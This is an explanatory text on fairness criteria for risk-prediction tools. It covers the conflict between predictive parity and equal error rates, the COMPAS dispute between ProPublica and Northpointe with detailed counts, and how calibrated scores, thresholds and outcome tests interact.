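The FPR and TPR both rise with the base rate. The TPR is s·PPV/p, where s is the share of the group flagged and p is the base rate. It rises because s grows more than in proportion to p, unless every negative prediction is correct. The FPR is s·(1 − PPV)/(1 − p), which rises because s grows while 1 − p shrinks. The group with the higher base rate therefore has a larger share of its harmless members flagged and a smaller share of its future offenders missed.

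The formula also limits which groups can have the same PPV and NPV. For an informative tool, the selection rate lies between 0 and 100 percent only if the base rate lies between 1 − NPV and PPV. A tool can therefore have a PPV of 60 percent and an NPV of 80 percent only in groups with base rates between 20 and 60 percent. If 70 percent of a group are rearrested, predictions of rearrest that are right only 60 percent of the time would be worse than picking people at random. Benger and Ligett show that the available scores impose further limits. For example, when a score is the actual probability of the outcome, no tool based on it can have a PPV above the group's highest score.

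### Two examples from Berk and colleagues

In the parole example of Berk and colleagues, retuning the tool for men raised their negative predictive value to match the women's. It also halved the men's false negative rate, so the error rates were no longer equal, and widened the gap in positive predictive value from 15 to 20 points.

Retuning could not have made the men's PPV and NPV both equal to the women's. The women's PPV and NPV are both 60 percent, which is possible only when the base rate is between 40 and 60 percent, and the men's base rate is 67 percent.

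Berk and colleagues also studied 13,396 Black and 6,604 white real defendants in a jurisdiction where there were concerns about racial bias in release decisions. A positive prediction meant that the defendant was predicted to be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of arraignment, the defendant's first appearance in court. The base rate of such arrests was 11 percent for Black defendants and 6 percent for white defendants.

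The researchers trained a separate model for each group using random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. They first made the model for white defendants as accurate as possible, then tuned the model for Black defendants until its predictions of no violent arrest were about as reliable as the first model's.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of violent arrest | 11% | 6% |
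| NPV | 93% | 94% |
| FPR | 24% | 2% |
| FNR | 49% | 93% |

Among people who were not arrested for violence, the models wrongly flagged 24 percent of Black defendants and 2 percent of white defendants. Among people who were arrested for violence, the models missed about half of Black defendants and nearly all white defendants. Berk and colleagues call the result conditional use accuracy equality, but they matched only the NPVs. The reported rates imply PPVs of about 21 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, though rounding makes the second figure uncertain.

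Given the base rates, matching the NPVs required some difference in error rates, but not one this large. A model for white defendants with an FPR of 24 percent and an FNR of 72 percent would also have had an NPV of 94 percent. It would have eliminated the FPR gap and reduced the FNR gap from 44 to 23 points. But it would have been a poor model, because only 7 percent of its positive predictions would have been correct.

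How the models were tuned helps explain the size of the gap. Predicting no violent arrest for every white defendant would have been right 94 percent of the time, so a model optimized for accuracy could gain little by flagging anyone. The same prediction would have been right for only 89 percent of Black defendants. To raise the NPV to 93 percent, the model for Black defendants had to identify about half of those later arrested for violence, and it also flagged many who were not.

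Berk and colleagues also note that the two models relied on different information. The age at which a defendant was first charged as an adult was very important in the model for Black defendants but not in the one for white defendants. The model for Black defendants made about 4.2 false positives for each false negative, while the model for white defendants made about 3.1 false negatives for each false positive.

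If both models had the error rates of the model for Black defendants, the NPVs would have been 93 and 96 percent. Equal error rates would therefore have been mathematically possible if the NPVs had been allowed to differ by three points. The PPVs would have been further apart, at 21 and 12 percent. We don't know whether a model with those error rates could have been built from the data on white defendants.

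### The same conflict for risk scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores that are meant to be probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, in their strict sense that scores match observed frequencies.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

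They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof starts by adding up the scores in one group. If 100 people have a score of 0.37, their scores add up to 37, and calibration means that 37 of them have the outcome. The sum of all the scores in the group therefore equals the number of people who have the outcome, so the average score equals the base rate p.

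Now let y be the average score of people who have the outcome, and x the average score of people who do not. The group's average score is p·y + (1 − p)·x, and calibration makes this equal to p. Rearranging gives:

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, this is possible only when y = 1 and x = 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else. If y is 0.7 in both groups, for example, x must be 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50 percent and 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30 percent.

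The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, and to yes-or-no predictions. We can treat a positive prediction as a score equal to the PPV and a negative prediction as a score equal to 1 − NPV. Calibration within groups then means equal PPVs and NPVs across groups, and the balance conditions mean equal error rates. Chouldechova's result requires only equal PPVs, so it has the extra exception for tools that make no false positives.

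Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee that a given score meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone a score equal to the shared base rate always meets all three, though a judge can't use it to distinguish between individuals. If the base rates differ, even this approach fails, because calibration then requires a different score for each group, which breaks both balance conditions.

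### How large is the conflict when approximate equality is enough?

Few people would object to false positive rates of 20 and 21 percent. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But "nearly" can include a wide range of differences, and the statement of the theorem does not specify what a tolerance of, say, five percentage points would allow.

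Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove the exact result by splitting each group's average score according to the outcome. The same split gives a formula for approximate equality. For a score that is calibrated in groups A and B:

(p_A − p_B) × (1 − (y_B − x_B)) = p_A·(y_A − y_B) + (1 − p_A)·(x_A − x_B)

The right side is a weighted average of the two differences that the balance conditions require to be zero. The left side is the gap in base rates multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the score better separates people who have the outcome from those who don't.

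If both differences on the right are at most five points, the left side is also at most five points. The average scores of the two kinds of people in group B must then be at least 75 points apart if the base-rate gap is 20 points, and at least 50 points apart if the gap is 10 points. In the earlier example with a PPV of 60 percent and an NPV of 80 percent, the averages are only 14 points apart at a base rate of 30 percent. A calibrated score therefore has to be very accurate for its error rates to be nearly equal across the groups.

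The same is true of yes-or-no predictions when both predictive values are equal. The next table shows error rates for groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent.

| PPV in both groups | NPV in both groups | FPR at 50% | FPR at 30% | FNR at 50% | FNR at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 14% | 10% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 23% | 8% | 9% | 24% |
| 95% | 95% | 5% | 2% | 5% | 12% |

Better prediction greatly reduces the gaps, but even in the last row the FNRs are seven percentage points apart. The size of the gaps also depends on which predictive values the groups share. Benger and Ligett developed a method to find the shared values that minimize the gaps, and report that the resulting predictions are often nearly as good as the best available.

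Bell, Bynum and colleagues are much more optimistic about approximate equality in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They require the PPV, FPR and FNR to be close across groups, but not the NPV. In one analysis, they rounded all rates to whole percentages and counted the combinations that satisfied the constraints. Across all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Solutions were more common when the base rates were near 50 percent and when the PPV was high.

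These findings fit the arithmetic. Take the tool with a TPR of 70 percent, an FPR of 20 percent and a PPV of 60 percent in a group with a base rate of 30 percent. If each measure can differ by up to five points between groups, a second group's TPR can be as low as 65 percent and its FPR as high as 25 percent. At those rates, the second group's PPV is 63 percent if its base rate is 40 percent, but 72 percent, outside the tolerance, if its base rate is 50 percent. A more accurate tool can stay within the tolerance even when the base rates are 30 and 50 percent. With a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 8 percent in the first group, and 85 and 13 percent in the second, the PPVs are 83 and 87 percent.

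Bell and colleagues also used five real data sets, covering school exams, loan default, diabetes and topics from the American census such as employment. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of dividing people into groups, such as sex or race. For all but three combinations, they found at least one selection size that could satisfy all three constraints if 30 percent of the selected people were false positives.

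The size of the base-rate gap did not alone determine whether a solution existed. One case that failed was a German exam in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones, a gap of 18 points. For long journeys to work in New York, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, at 21 points, but solutions existed for selections of up to 55 percent of people. The New York base rates were closer to 50 percent.

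These experiments show less about real tools than they appear to, because the program that chose the people already knew their outcomes. It could pick whatever mix of correct and incorrect predictions met the constraints. A real tool has only the information available before the outcome, which may not allow the same selection. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a usable model is a separate problem, which they leave open.

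Some of the solutions also depend on selecting few people. In the diabetes data, 90 percent of women and 45 percent of men had the outcome, yet solutions existed when the program selected 5 to 10 percent of patients. Bell and colleagues argue that smaller selections help because they raise the PPV, but the experiment fixed the share of false positives. A simpler explanation is that selecting few people keeps the TPR and FPR low in every group. With 5 percent selected, the overall TPR is about 6 percent and the overall FPR about 4 percent, which limits how much the rates can differ between groups.

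Suppose a tool has a TPR of 10 percent in two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. If its FPR is 7 percent in the first group and 3 percent in the second, its PPV is 59 percent in both. The tool meets a five-point tolerance on all three measures that Bell and colleagues use, but its NPV is 51 percent in the first group and 72 percent in the second. It flags so few people that the NPV in each group stays close to the share of that group who would not be rearrested. Adding NPV to the requirements would rule this tool out.

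FPRs of 7 and 3 percent are close if we compare them by difference, which is only four points, but not if we compare them by ratio, because harmless people in the first group are more than twice as likely to be flagged. At equal PPV and equal FNR, better prediction can make the difference as small as we like, but the ratio stays at 2.3 until there are no false positives left. Someone who judges fairness by ratios will therefore find the conflict just as severe for a very accurate tool as for a poor one. Using narrower groups, such as combinations of race and sex, tends to make the conflict worse, because the largest gap in base rates between groups can only stay the same or grow.

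## What did the dispute over the COMPAS risk tool establish?

COMPAS is the best-known example of the conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates. In May 2016, ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. In July, the company that sold it replied that its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides used the same data, and their figures were largely correct. In this example, the outcome is a new arrest within two years, and a positive prediction is a medium or high score for risk of recidivism.

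### The tool and the test

Northpointe, now equivant, developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) in the 1990s to help officials decide how to supervise and treat offenders. The tool draws on 137 questions about criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes, and produces 43 scales, according to Severson's *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026). Most of the questions identify a person's needs and are not used in the risk scores, as equivant points out in its *Official Response to Science Advances*.

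Each COMPAS risk scale runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores are deciles that rank a person against a reference population, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of arrest. COMPAS can therefore be calibrated only in the looser sense that people with the same score are arrested at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Northpointe has published which variables enter each scale but not their weights, so outsiders mostly judge the tool by comparing scores with outcomes.

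The tool is still in use. The New Mexico jail that Severson studied uses it to assign inmates to custody levels, and equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* describes a revised version, COMPAS-R Core.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters tested scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The reporters obtained 2013 and 2014 scores for 18,610 people, kept the 11,757 whom staff had assessed before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, about 4 percent had matching errors.

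The reporters counted a new arrest as recidivism if it led to a jail booking for a later offense, but excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. Their error tables covered 7,214 people with at least two years of records. They grouped medium scores with high ones because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

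### The counts for Black and white defendants

ProPublica's tables contain 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 532 (FN) | 1,369 (TP) | 1,901 |
| Black, no new arrest | 990 (TN) | 805 (FP) | 1,795 |
| White, new arrest | 461 (FN) | 505 (TP) | 966 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 (TN) | 349 (FP) | 1,488 |

These counts give the following measures.

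| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Selection rate | 59% | 35% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| NPV | 65% | 71% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
| Error ratio | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.61 | 2.23 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica based its case on false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

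The recidivism base rates in ProPublica's data are probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing error raised the overall rate from 36 to 45 percent. The error distorts the positive and negative predictive values but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates.

Under Chouldechova's identity, most of the gap in FPR follows from the base rates, if we take equal PPV and equal FNR as the starting point. The FPR for Black defendants is 1.91 times the FPR for white defendants. Black defendants' base-rate odds are 1.63 times as high, so at equal PPV and equal FNR their FPR would also be 1.63 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, which multiplies the ratio by 1.38, while their slightly higher PPV multiplies it by 0.85.

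### Northpointe's defense

In its July 2016 technical report, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*, Northpointe argued that a judge can use the PPV but not the FPR or the FNR, because those two depend on an outcome that is still unknown. In a passage that ProPublica quotes, the company wrote that such errors were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The PPV was 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

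Northpointe (now equivant) also objected that ProPublica had neglected base rates. Its *Response to ProPublica* attributes the finding of bias to this neglect and maintains that the scales are equally accurate for both groups. Northpointe argues that even an unbiased scoring rule should be expected to produce unequal error rates when two groups have different distributions of risk.

Northpointe also accused ProPublica of presenting the false positive rate as if it were one minus the positive predictive value. ProPublica had calculated the rates correctly, but its wording sometimes justified the complaint. In its general reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that 45 percent of Black defendants with higher scores were misclassified, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Those figures are the shares of arrest-free defendants who had higher scores. Among defendants with higher scores,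 37 percent of Black and 41 percent of white defendants stayed arrest-free, so this measure slightly favors Black defendants.

ProPublica's later article *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* makes a similar mistake about low scores. It states that low-scoring white defendants are far more likely to face new charges than low-scoring Black defendants. But in ProPublica's own table, 29 percent of low-scoring white defendants and 35 percent of low-scoring Black defendants were rearrested.

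That difference also matters for Northpointe's defense. The four-point gap in PPV could just about be due to chance in these samples, but the six-point gap in NPV is very unlikely to be. COMPAS therefore came close to predictive parity, but it is harder to claim that it met the stricter criterion, conditional use accuracy equality.

Among defendants labeled "low" and among those labeled "medium or high", a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants had a new arrest. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk of a new arrest relative to that of white defendants, we would see the reverse.

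Meeting the stricter criterion of equal PPV and equal NPV would also have made the error rates more unequal. Suppose COMPAS had a PPV of 61 percent and an NPV of 69 percent in both groups, which are its values for all defendants together. At the recorded base rates, the FPR would be 55 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and the FNR would be 19 and 57 percent, respectively. The gap in FPR would grow from 21 to 37 percentage points. COMPAS's actual NPV was lower for Black defendants, which weakens Northpointe's claim but is also one reason the disparity ProPublica reported was not larger.

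### ProPublica's replies

In its technical reply, ProPublica answered the charge about base rates by pointing to the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on base rates when the error rates are fixed. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, so the test performed differently by race. ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score.

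The figures are right, but the conclusion rests on a confusion between the likelihood ratio and the PPV. A medium or high score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants, from 0.65 to 1.45, and by 1.61 for Black defendants, from 1.06 to 1.70. The score was stronger evidence of a new arrest for white defendants, but white defendants with a medium or high score were still less likely to have a new arrest than Black defendants with one.

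When base rates differ, near-equal PPVs require a gap in likelihood ratios. The base-rate odds were 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so exactly equal PPVs would have required a likelihood ratio 1.63 times as high for white defendants. The actual ratio was only 1.39 times as high, so the PPV was slightly higher for Black defendants. The objection about likelihood ratios is therefore another form of the objection about error rates and gives no separate evidence of a fault in the tool.

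In its general reply, ProPublica compared the number of people with higher scores to the number with a new arrest. COMPAS put 59 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, although only 51 percent had a new arrest. It put 35 percent of white defendants there, although 39 percent had one. The selection rate minus the base rate equals the false positives minus the false negatives, as a share of the group. ProPublica was therefore objecting to the ratio between the two kinds of error. COMPAS did fail treatment equality, which requires that ratio to be the same for each group.

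On Berk and colleagues' interpretation, missing one future arrest in effect counted as much as 1.5 false alarms for Black defendants but only 0.76 for white defendants. Applying the same cutoff to everyone can produce these weights when the groups have different distributions of scores, even if nobody at Northpointe or in the county chose them.

ProPublica also used a logistic regression, which estimates how several factors together affect the odds of an outcome. After adjusting for criminal history, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was later arrested again, it found that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded from this that base rates did not fully explain the disparity.

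But even an accurate score will usually rate members of a higher-risk group who are not arrested as riskier. The other factors in the regression capture some of this difference, but COMPAS may use other information that helps predict arrest. The regression shows that the listed factors do not explain the whole racial gap in scores. To learn whether the rest of the gap was unwarranted, we have to check whether people with the same score had the same arrest rate.

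### Did a score mean the same thing for both groups?

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp examined that question in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (*Federal Probation*, September 2016), using 5,278 defendants from ProPublica's data. They followed the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is free of predictive bias if a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in every group. This criterion is the looser sense of calibration within groups.

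The following table shows the share of defendants at each level who had a new arrest. The violence figures come from a second, smaller sample.

| Score level | Any arrest, white | Any arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

Flores and colleagues then reversed ProPublica's regressions, predicting arrest from the score instead of the score from arrest. Before they included the score, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest compared with white defendants of the same age and sex. Once they included it, the ratio fell to 1.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The score also predicted arrest about equally strongly in both groups. When one person with a new arrest and one without were chosen at random from the same group, the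 person with the arrest had the higher score 69 percent of the time among white defendants and 70 percent among Black defendants.

This is good evidence that the scores are approximately calibrated for arrests of any kind. The six-point gap at the low level is too large to be chance, but it may come partly from the mix of scores, if low-scoring Black defendants were more likely than low-scoring white defendants to have a 3 or 4 rather than a 1 or 2.

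The evidence is weaker for violent arrests. The race difference was again not significant once the score was included, but the estimated odds were 1.24 times as high for Black defendants, and the gap at the high level was nine points. A real difference can easily fall short of significance in a sample with few violent arrests. Any miscalibration would again mean that Black defendants were arrested more often than white defendants with the same score.

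Flores and colleagues also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on defendants awaiting trial. This is a weak criticism of ProPublica, because Broward County mainly used the scores on defendants awaiting trial, though it may be a reason to criticize the county.

They also objected to merging three risk levels into two and to counting a medium score as a prediction of arrest. When they counted only high scores as positive, the FPR fell from 42 to 14 percent for Black defendants and from 22 to 5 percent for white defendants. ProPublica had already addressed this point, noting that the higher cutoff made the disparity starker, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Both descriptions are accurate, because raising the cutoff cuts the difference from 20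 points to 9 but increases the ratio from 1.9 to 2.9.

Neither description mentions that the higher cutoff misses 62 percent of the Black defendants and 80 percent of the white defendants who had a new arrest. Chouldechova argues that this conflicts with the reasons for using such tools, since published estimates treat one false negative as equal in harm to between 2.6 and more than 15 false positives. With the higher cutoff, COMPAS made about 5 false negatives for each false positive among Black defendants and 11 among white defendants, which would make sense only if a false positive were far worse than a false negative.

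### What equal error rates would have required

A tool that gave Black defendants the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.23 for both groups. Multiplying that ratio by the base-rate odds of 1.06 for Black defendants gives odds of 2.36, or a positive predictive value of 70 percent. The value for white defendants would have stayed at 59 percent, so equal error rates would have produced an 11-point gap between the groups.

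The next table compares this with two other ways of changing the predictions for Black defendants. The predictions for white defendants stay the same in all three cases.

| Predictions for Black defendants | PPV | NPV | FPR | FNR | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as ProPublica tested it | 63% | 65% | 45% | 28% | 805 | 532 |
| With white defendants' FPR and FNR | 70% | 60% | 23% | 48% | 421 | 907 |
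| With white defendants' PPV and FPR | 59% | 52% | 23% | 68% | 421 | 1,292 |
| With white defendants' PPV and FNR | 59% | 55% | 38% | 48% | 687 | 907 |

Chouldechova calculated that equalizing the false positive rates while keeping the positive predictive values equal would require the false negative rate for Black defendants to rise to about 0.7. The rate from the table is 68 percent, which means the tool would miss 1,292 of the 1,901 Black defendants who had a new arrest. It would also put only 28 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, compared with 35 percent of white defendants, even though a larger share of Black defendants had a new arrest. A low score would add little information about Black defendants, since 52 percent of those with low scores would have no new arrest, compared with 49 percent of all Black defendants.

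Equalizing the FNR instead would leave a 15-point gap in the FPR. Chouldechova considers both options generally undesirable, because reducing the disparity among people who reoffend may increase it among people who do not, or the reverse. In at least some cases she prefers to let the PPVs differ. She shows that letting them differ by a few points already permits a wide range of error rates, although fully equalizing both rates here takes a difference of 11 points. This exceeds the tolerances of 5 and 10 points that she plots but is within her widest, 12.5 points.

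The 70 percent figure is close to the result Chouldechova got when she tried this on the Broward data. ProPublica reported that she changed how the scores were interpreted so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. The PPV stayed at 59 percent for white defendants and rose from 63 to 69 percent for Black defendants.

The higher PPV comes from flagging fewer people. In the table, moving from COMPAS as tested to equal error rates removes 384 false positives among Black defendants and adds 375 false negatives, while the share of correct predictions stays at 64 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each error is. If a false negative is at least 2.6 times as bad as a false positive, the change makes matters worse overall.

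Under those cost estimates, it would be better to equalize in the other direction, by giving white defendants the error rates of Black defendants. White defendants would then have about 318 more false positives and about 191 fewer false negatives, and their PPV would fall to 51 percent. Either change would satisfy error rate balance, so a court cannot use the criterion to decide whether to be more lenient with one group or harsher with the other.

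### From unequal errors to unequal penalties

Unequal error rates matter to defendants because courts act on the predictions. Chouldechova models this with a simple sentencing rule in which defendants predicted to be high-risk receive the maximum penalty, t_max, and everyone else receives the minimum, t_min. Her displayed formula swaps the two penalties, but her proof and results use them correctly.

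Under this rule, a group's average penalty is the minimum plus the range between minimum and maximum, multiplied by the share of the group predicted to be high risk. Among people who do not reoffend, that share is the FPR. The average penalties of Black and white defendants in this category therefore differ by:

(t_max − t_min) × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants)

Among people who do reoffend, the share is one minus the FNR, so the difference is:

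(t_max − t_min) × (FNR of white defendants − FNR of Black defendants)

If the minimum sentence is no time in jail and the maximum is 12 months, the COMPAS error rates would give the following average sentences.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 5.4 months | 2.8 months | 2.6 months |
| New arrest | 8.6 months | 6.3 months | 2.4 months |

Black defendants would spend longer in jail on average whether or not they had a new arrest. Among defendants with no new arrest, they would also be 1.9 times as likely to go to jail at all. Yet a judge who followed the rule would treat any two people with the same prediction identically, and so would never give a longer sentence because of race.

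Chouldechova also simulated sentences for the Broward defendants, using ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. She could not calculate each person's prior record score from the data, so she gave everyone the same one. She tried the all-or-nothing rule and a gradual one, under which the sentence rises in equal steps from the minimum at a score of 1 to the maximum at a score of 10. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences, both among those who reoffended and among those who did not, except in the most serious class of charges, which had too few defendants to draw a conclusion.

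No court imposed these sentences. For the all-or-nothing rule, the result follows directly from the error rates. The result for the gradual rule is more informative because that rule uses no cutoff. It shows that a court cannot remove the disparity simply by dropping the low-risk and high-risk categories and raising the penalty gradually with the score.

Chouldechova found that the gap in FPR persisted even among defendants with few prior offenses and among those whose current charge was only a misdemeanor. Among all defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a score above 4 were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and type of charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

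Her model applies only where a high score brings a harsher penalty. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending. In that setting, a higher false positive rate means that more people receive help they did not need, and the people with reason to complain are those whose low scores kept them out of the program.

### What the arithmetic settled

By the end of 2016, four research groups working separately had concluded that no score could be equally predictive for both races and also have the same error rates for both. ProPublica and Northpointe could therefore both be right about the numbers. The error rates alone don't prove that Northpointe designed COMPAS badly or built racial prejudice into it, and its mistakes may have burdened the two groups unequally even though the PPVs were similar.

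Equal PPVs would also have allowed patterns of error other than the one in Broward County, where Black defendants had a higher FPR and a lower FNR. A county willing to accept unequal PPVs could have avoided most of that disparity. ProPublica's headline about this research, that bias in risk scores is mathematically inevitable, therefore overstates the mathematical result.

The dispute also left open whether the tool was accurate enough to use. COMPAS met Meehl and Rosen's standard in both groups, because it was more accurate than predicting from the base rate alone. It was right for 64 percent of Black defendants, compared with 51 percent if every one had been predicted to be arrested, and for 67 percent of white defendants, compared with 61 percent if none had. But about four in ten defendants with a medium or high score were not later arrested, and a court cannot determine from a comparison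 between groups whether that is accurate enough to justify detaining someone.

Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks what we would think of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime they might commit, or to a score that defendants find hard to understand and challenge. The arithmetic also did not settle whether arrests are a fair measure of crime or which inequality is worse, a question Chouldechova regards as social and ethical.

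Broward County told ProPublica that it had not changed how it used the scores. The county could have changed this without a new tool, since Chouldechova equalized the error rates by reinterpreting the existing scores. Part of the disparity that ProPublica attributed to the software therefore depended on where people set the cutoff between low and higher risk.

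## How can a risk score be cut so that its positive predictions are equally reliable?

As Chouldechova noted, a calibrated score cut at the same threshold for everyone does not necessarily satisfy predictive parity. A lender that wants equal PPVs can set a different threshold for each group, leave some decisions to someone else, or learn more about its applicants. Most of the examples here come from lending, where a positive prediction is a prediction of repayment, but in the COMPAS examples it is a prediction of rearrest.

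### One threshold, two PPVs

Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The scores are calibrated in the strict sense, so 60 percent of applicants who score 0.6 in either group would repay a loan. Groups A and B have 200 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.8 | 50 (25%) | 10 (5%) |
| Score of 0.6 | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) |
| Score of 0.4 | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) |
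| Score of 0.2 | 50 (25%) | 80 (40%) |
| Base rate of repayment | 50% | 38% |
| PPV with a threshold of 0.6 | 70% | 64% |

With a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves 100 people in A, half with a score of 0.6 and half with 0.8, so 70 percent of them repay. In B it approves 50 people, 40 with a score of 0.6 and 10 with 0.8, so only 64 percent repay. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) shows that, in general, the PPV of a calibrated score is the average score of the people at or above the threshold.

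A threshold of 0.8 gives equal PPVs here because everyone above it has the same score. Canetti and colleagues prove that approving just the people with the top score is the only single-threshold rule that equalizes PPVs however the scores are distributed, as long as the same scores occur in every group. But this rule would approve only 5 percent of group B, and when scores are continuous, no set of people shares the top score.

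The direction of the gap is often predictable. In the table, the number of people from A for each person from B rises with the score, from 0.6 at a score of 0.2 to 5 at a score of 0.8. Statisticians call this pattern a monotone likelihood ratio, where the ratio compares the two groups and is not the TPR divided by the FPR. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, proves that when a calibrated score has this pattern, the group with the higher base rate has the higher PPV and the lower NPV at any single threshold, except in special cases where the groups' values are equal. That group also has the higher selection rate, the higher FPR and the lower FNR.

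Camp found that the COMPAS scores of Black and white defendants fit this pattern. A calibrated score would therefore produce gaps in the same direction as those in ProPublica's data, where PPV is higher and NPV is lower for Black defendants.

Some widely used fairness software uses the rule that the ratio between two groups' rates must lie between 80 and 125 percent. In the lending example, the FPR is 30 percent in A and 15 percent in B, and the selection rates are 50 and 25 percent. An audit with such software would flag both disparities, although the lender applied one threshold to a perfectly calibrated score.

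### Infra-marginality and the outcome test

A lender's standard is the lowest chance of repayment it accepts, which in the example is 60 percent for both groups. The PPV is the average chance of repayment among everyone the lender approves, including people far above the threshold, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

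The problem undermines a popular test for discrimination, the economist Gary Becker's outcome test, which compares how often decisions succeed in different groups. As Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Becker argued that even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, those who get loans should repay as often as white borrowers do, unless the lender discriminates. If they repay more often, the lender has probably approved only exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

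If we count each approval as a prediction of repayment, the outcome test checks whether a lender's decisions satisfy predictive parity. The test is attractive because it needs no information about rejected applicants or about what the lender knew. According to *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), researchers have applied it to lending, policing and scientific publishing. The inference is reversed for police searches, where a lower success rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker grounds.

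In the lending example, the test would find discrimination against group A because A's borrowers repay more often, even though the lender held both groups to the same standard. Simoiu and colleagues give a starker hypothetical case, in which white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband and Black drivers have either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10 percent chance will succeed in 75 percent of their searches of white drivers and 50 percent of their searches of Black drivers. They would get the same success rates with a threshold of 2 percent or 45 percent, so we can infer almost nothing about the threshold from the success rates.

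An auditor who knew each person's chance of repayment would not need the test. But as *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) points out in a similar example about hiring, an auditor often can't observe how qualifications are distributed in each group.

Adding the selection rates helps, but not always. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71 percent of one group and 64 percent of another, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. These rates suggest bias against the first group. That is correct in one situation, where officers search members of the first group if their chance of carrying contraband is at least 30 percent, and members of the second if it is at least 35 percent. In the other situation, the thresholds are 30 and 25 percent, so the bias is against the second group. The rates are the same because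 risk varies more widely in the second group, which makes its members who carry contraband easier to identify.

Simoiu and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the distributions of risk together. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, object that the data alone can't determine these estimates, so they depend on the form of the model. Other researchers have estimated outcomes for people right at the threshold, but this requires cases to reach individual decision-makers roughly at random.

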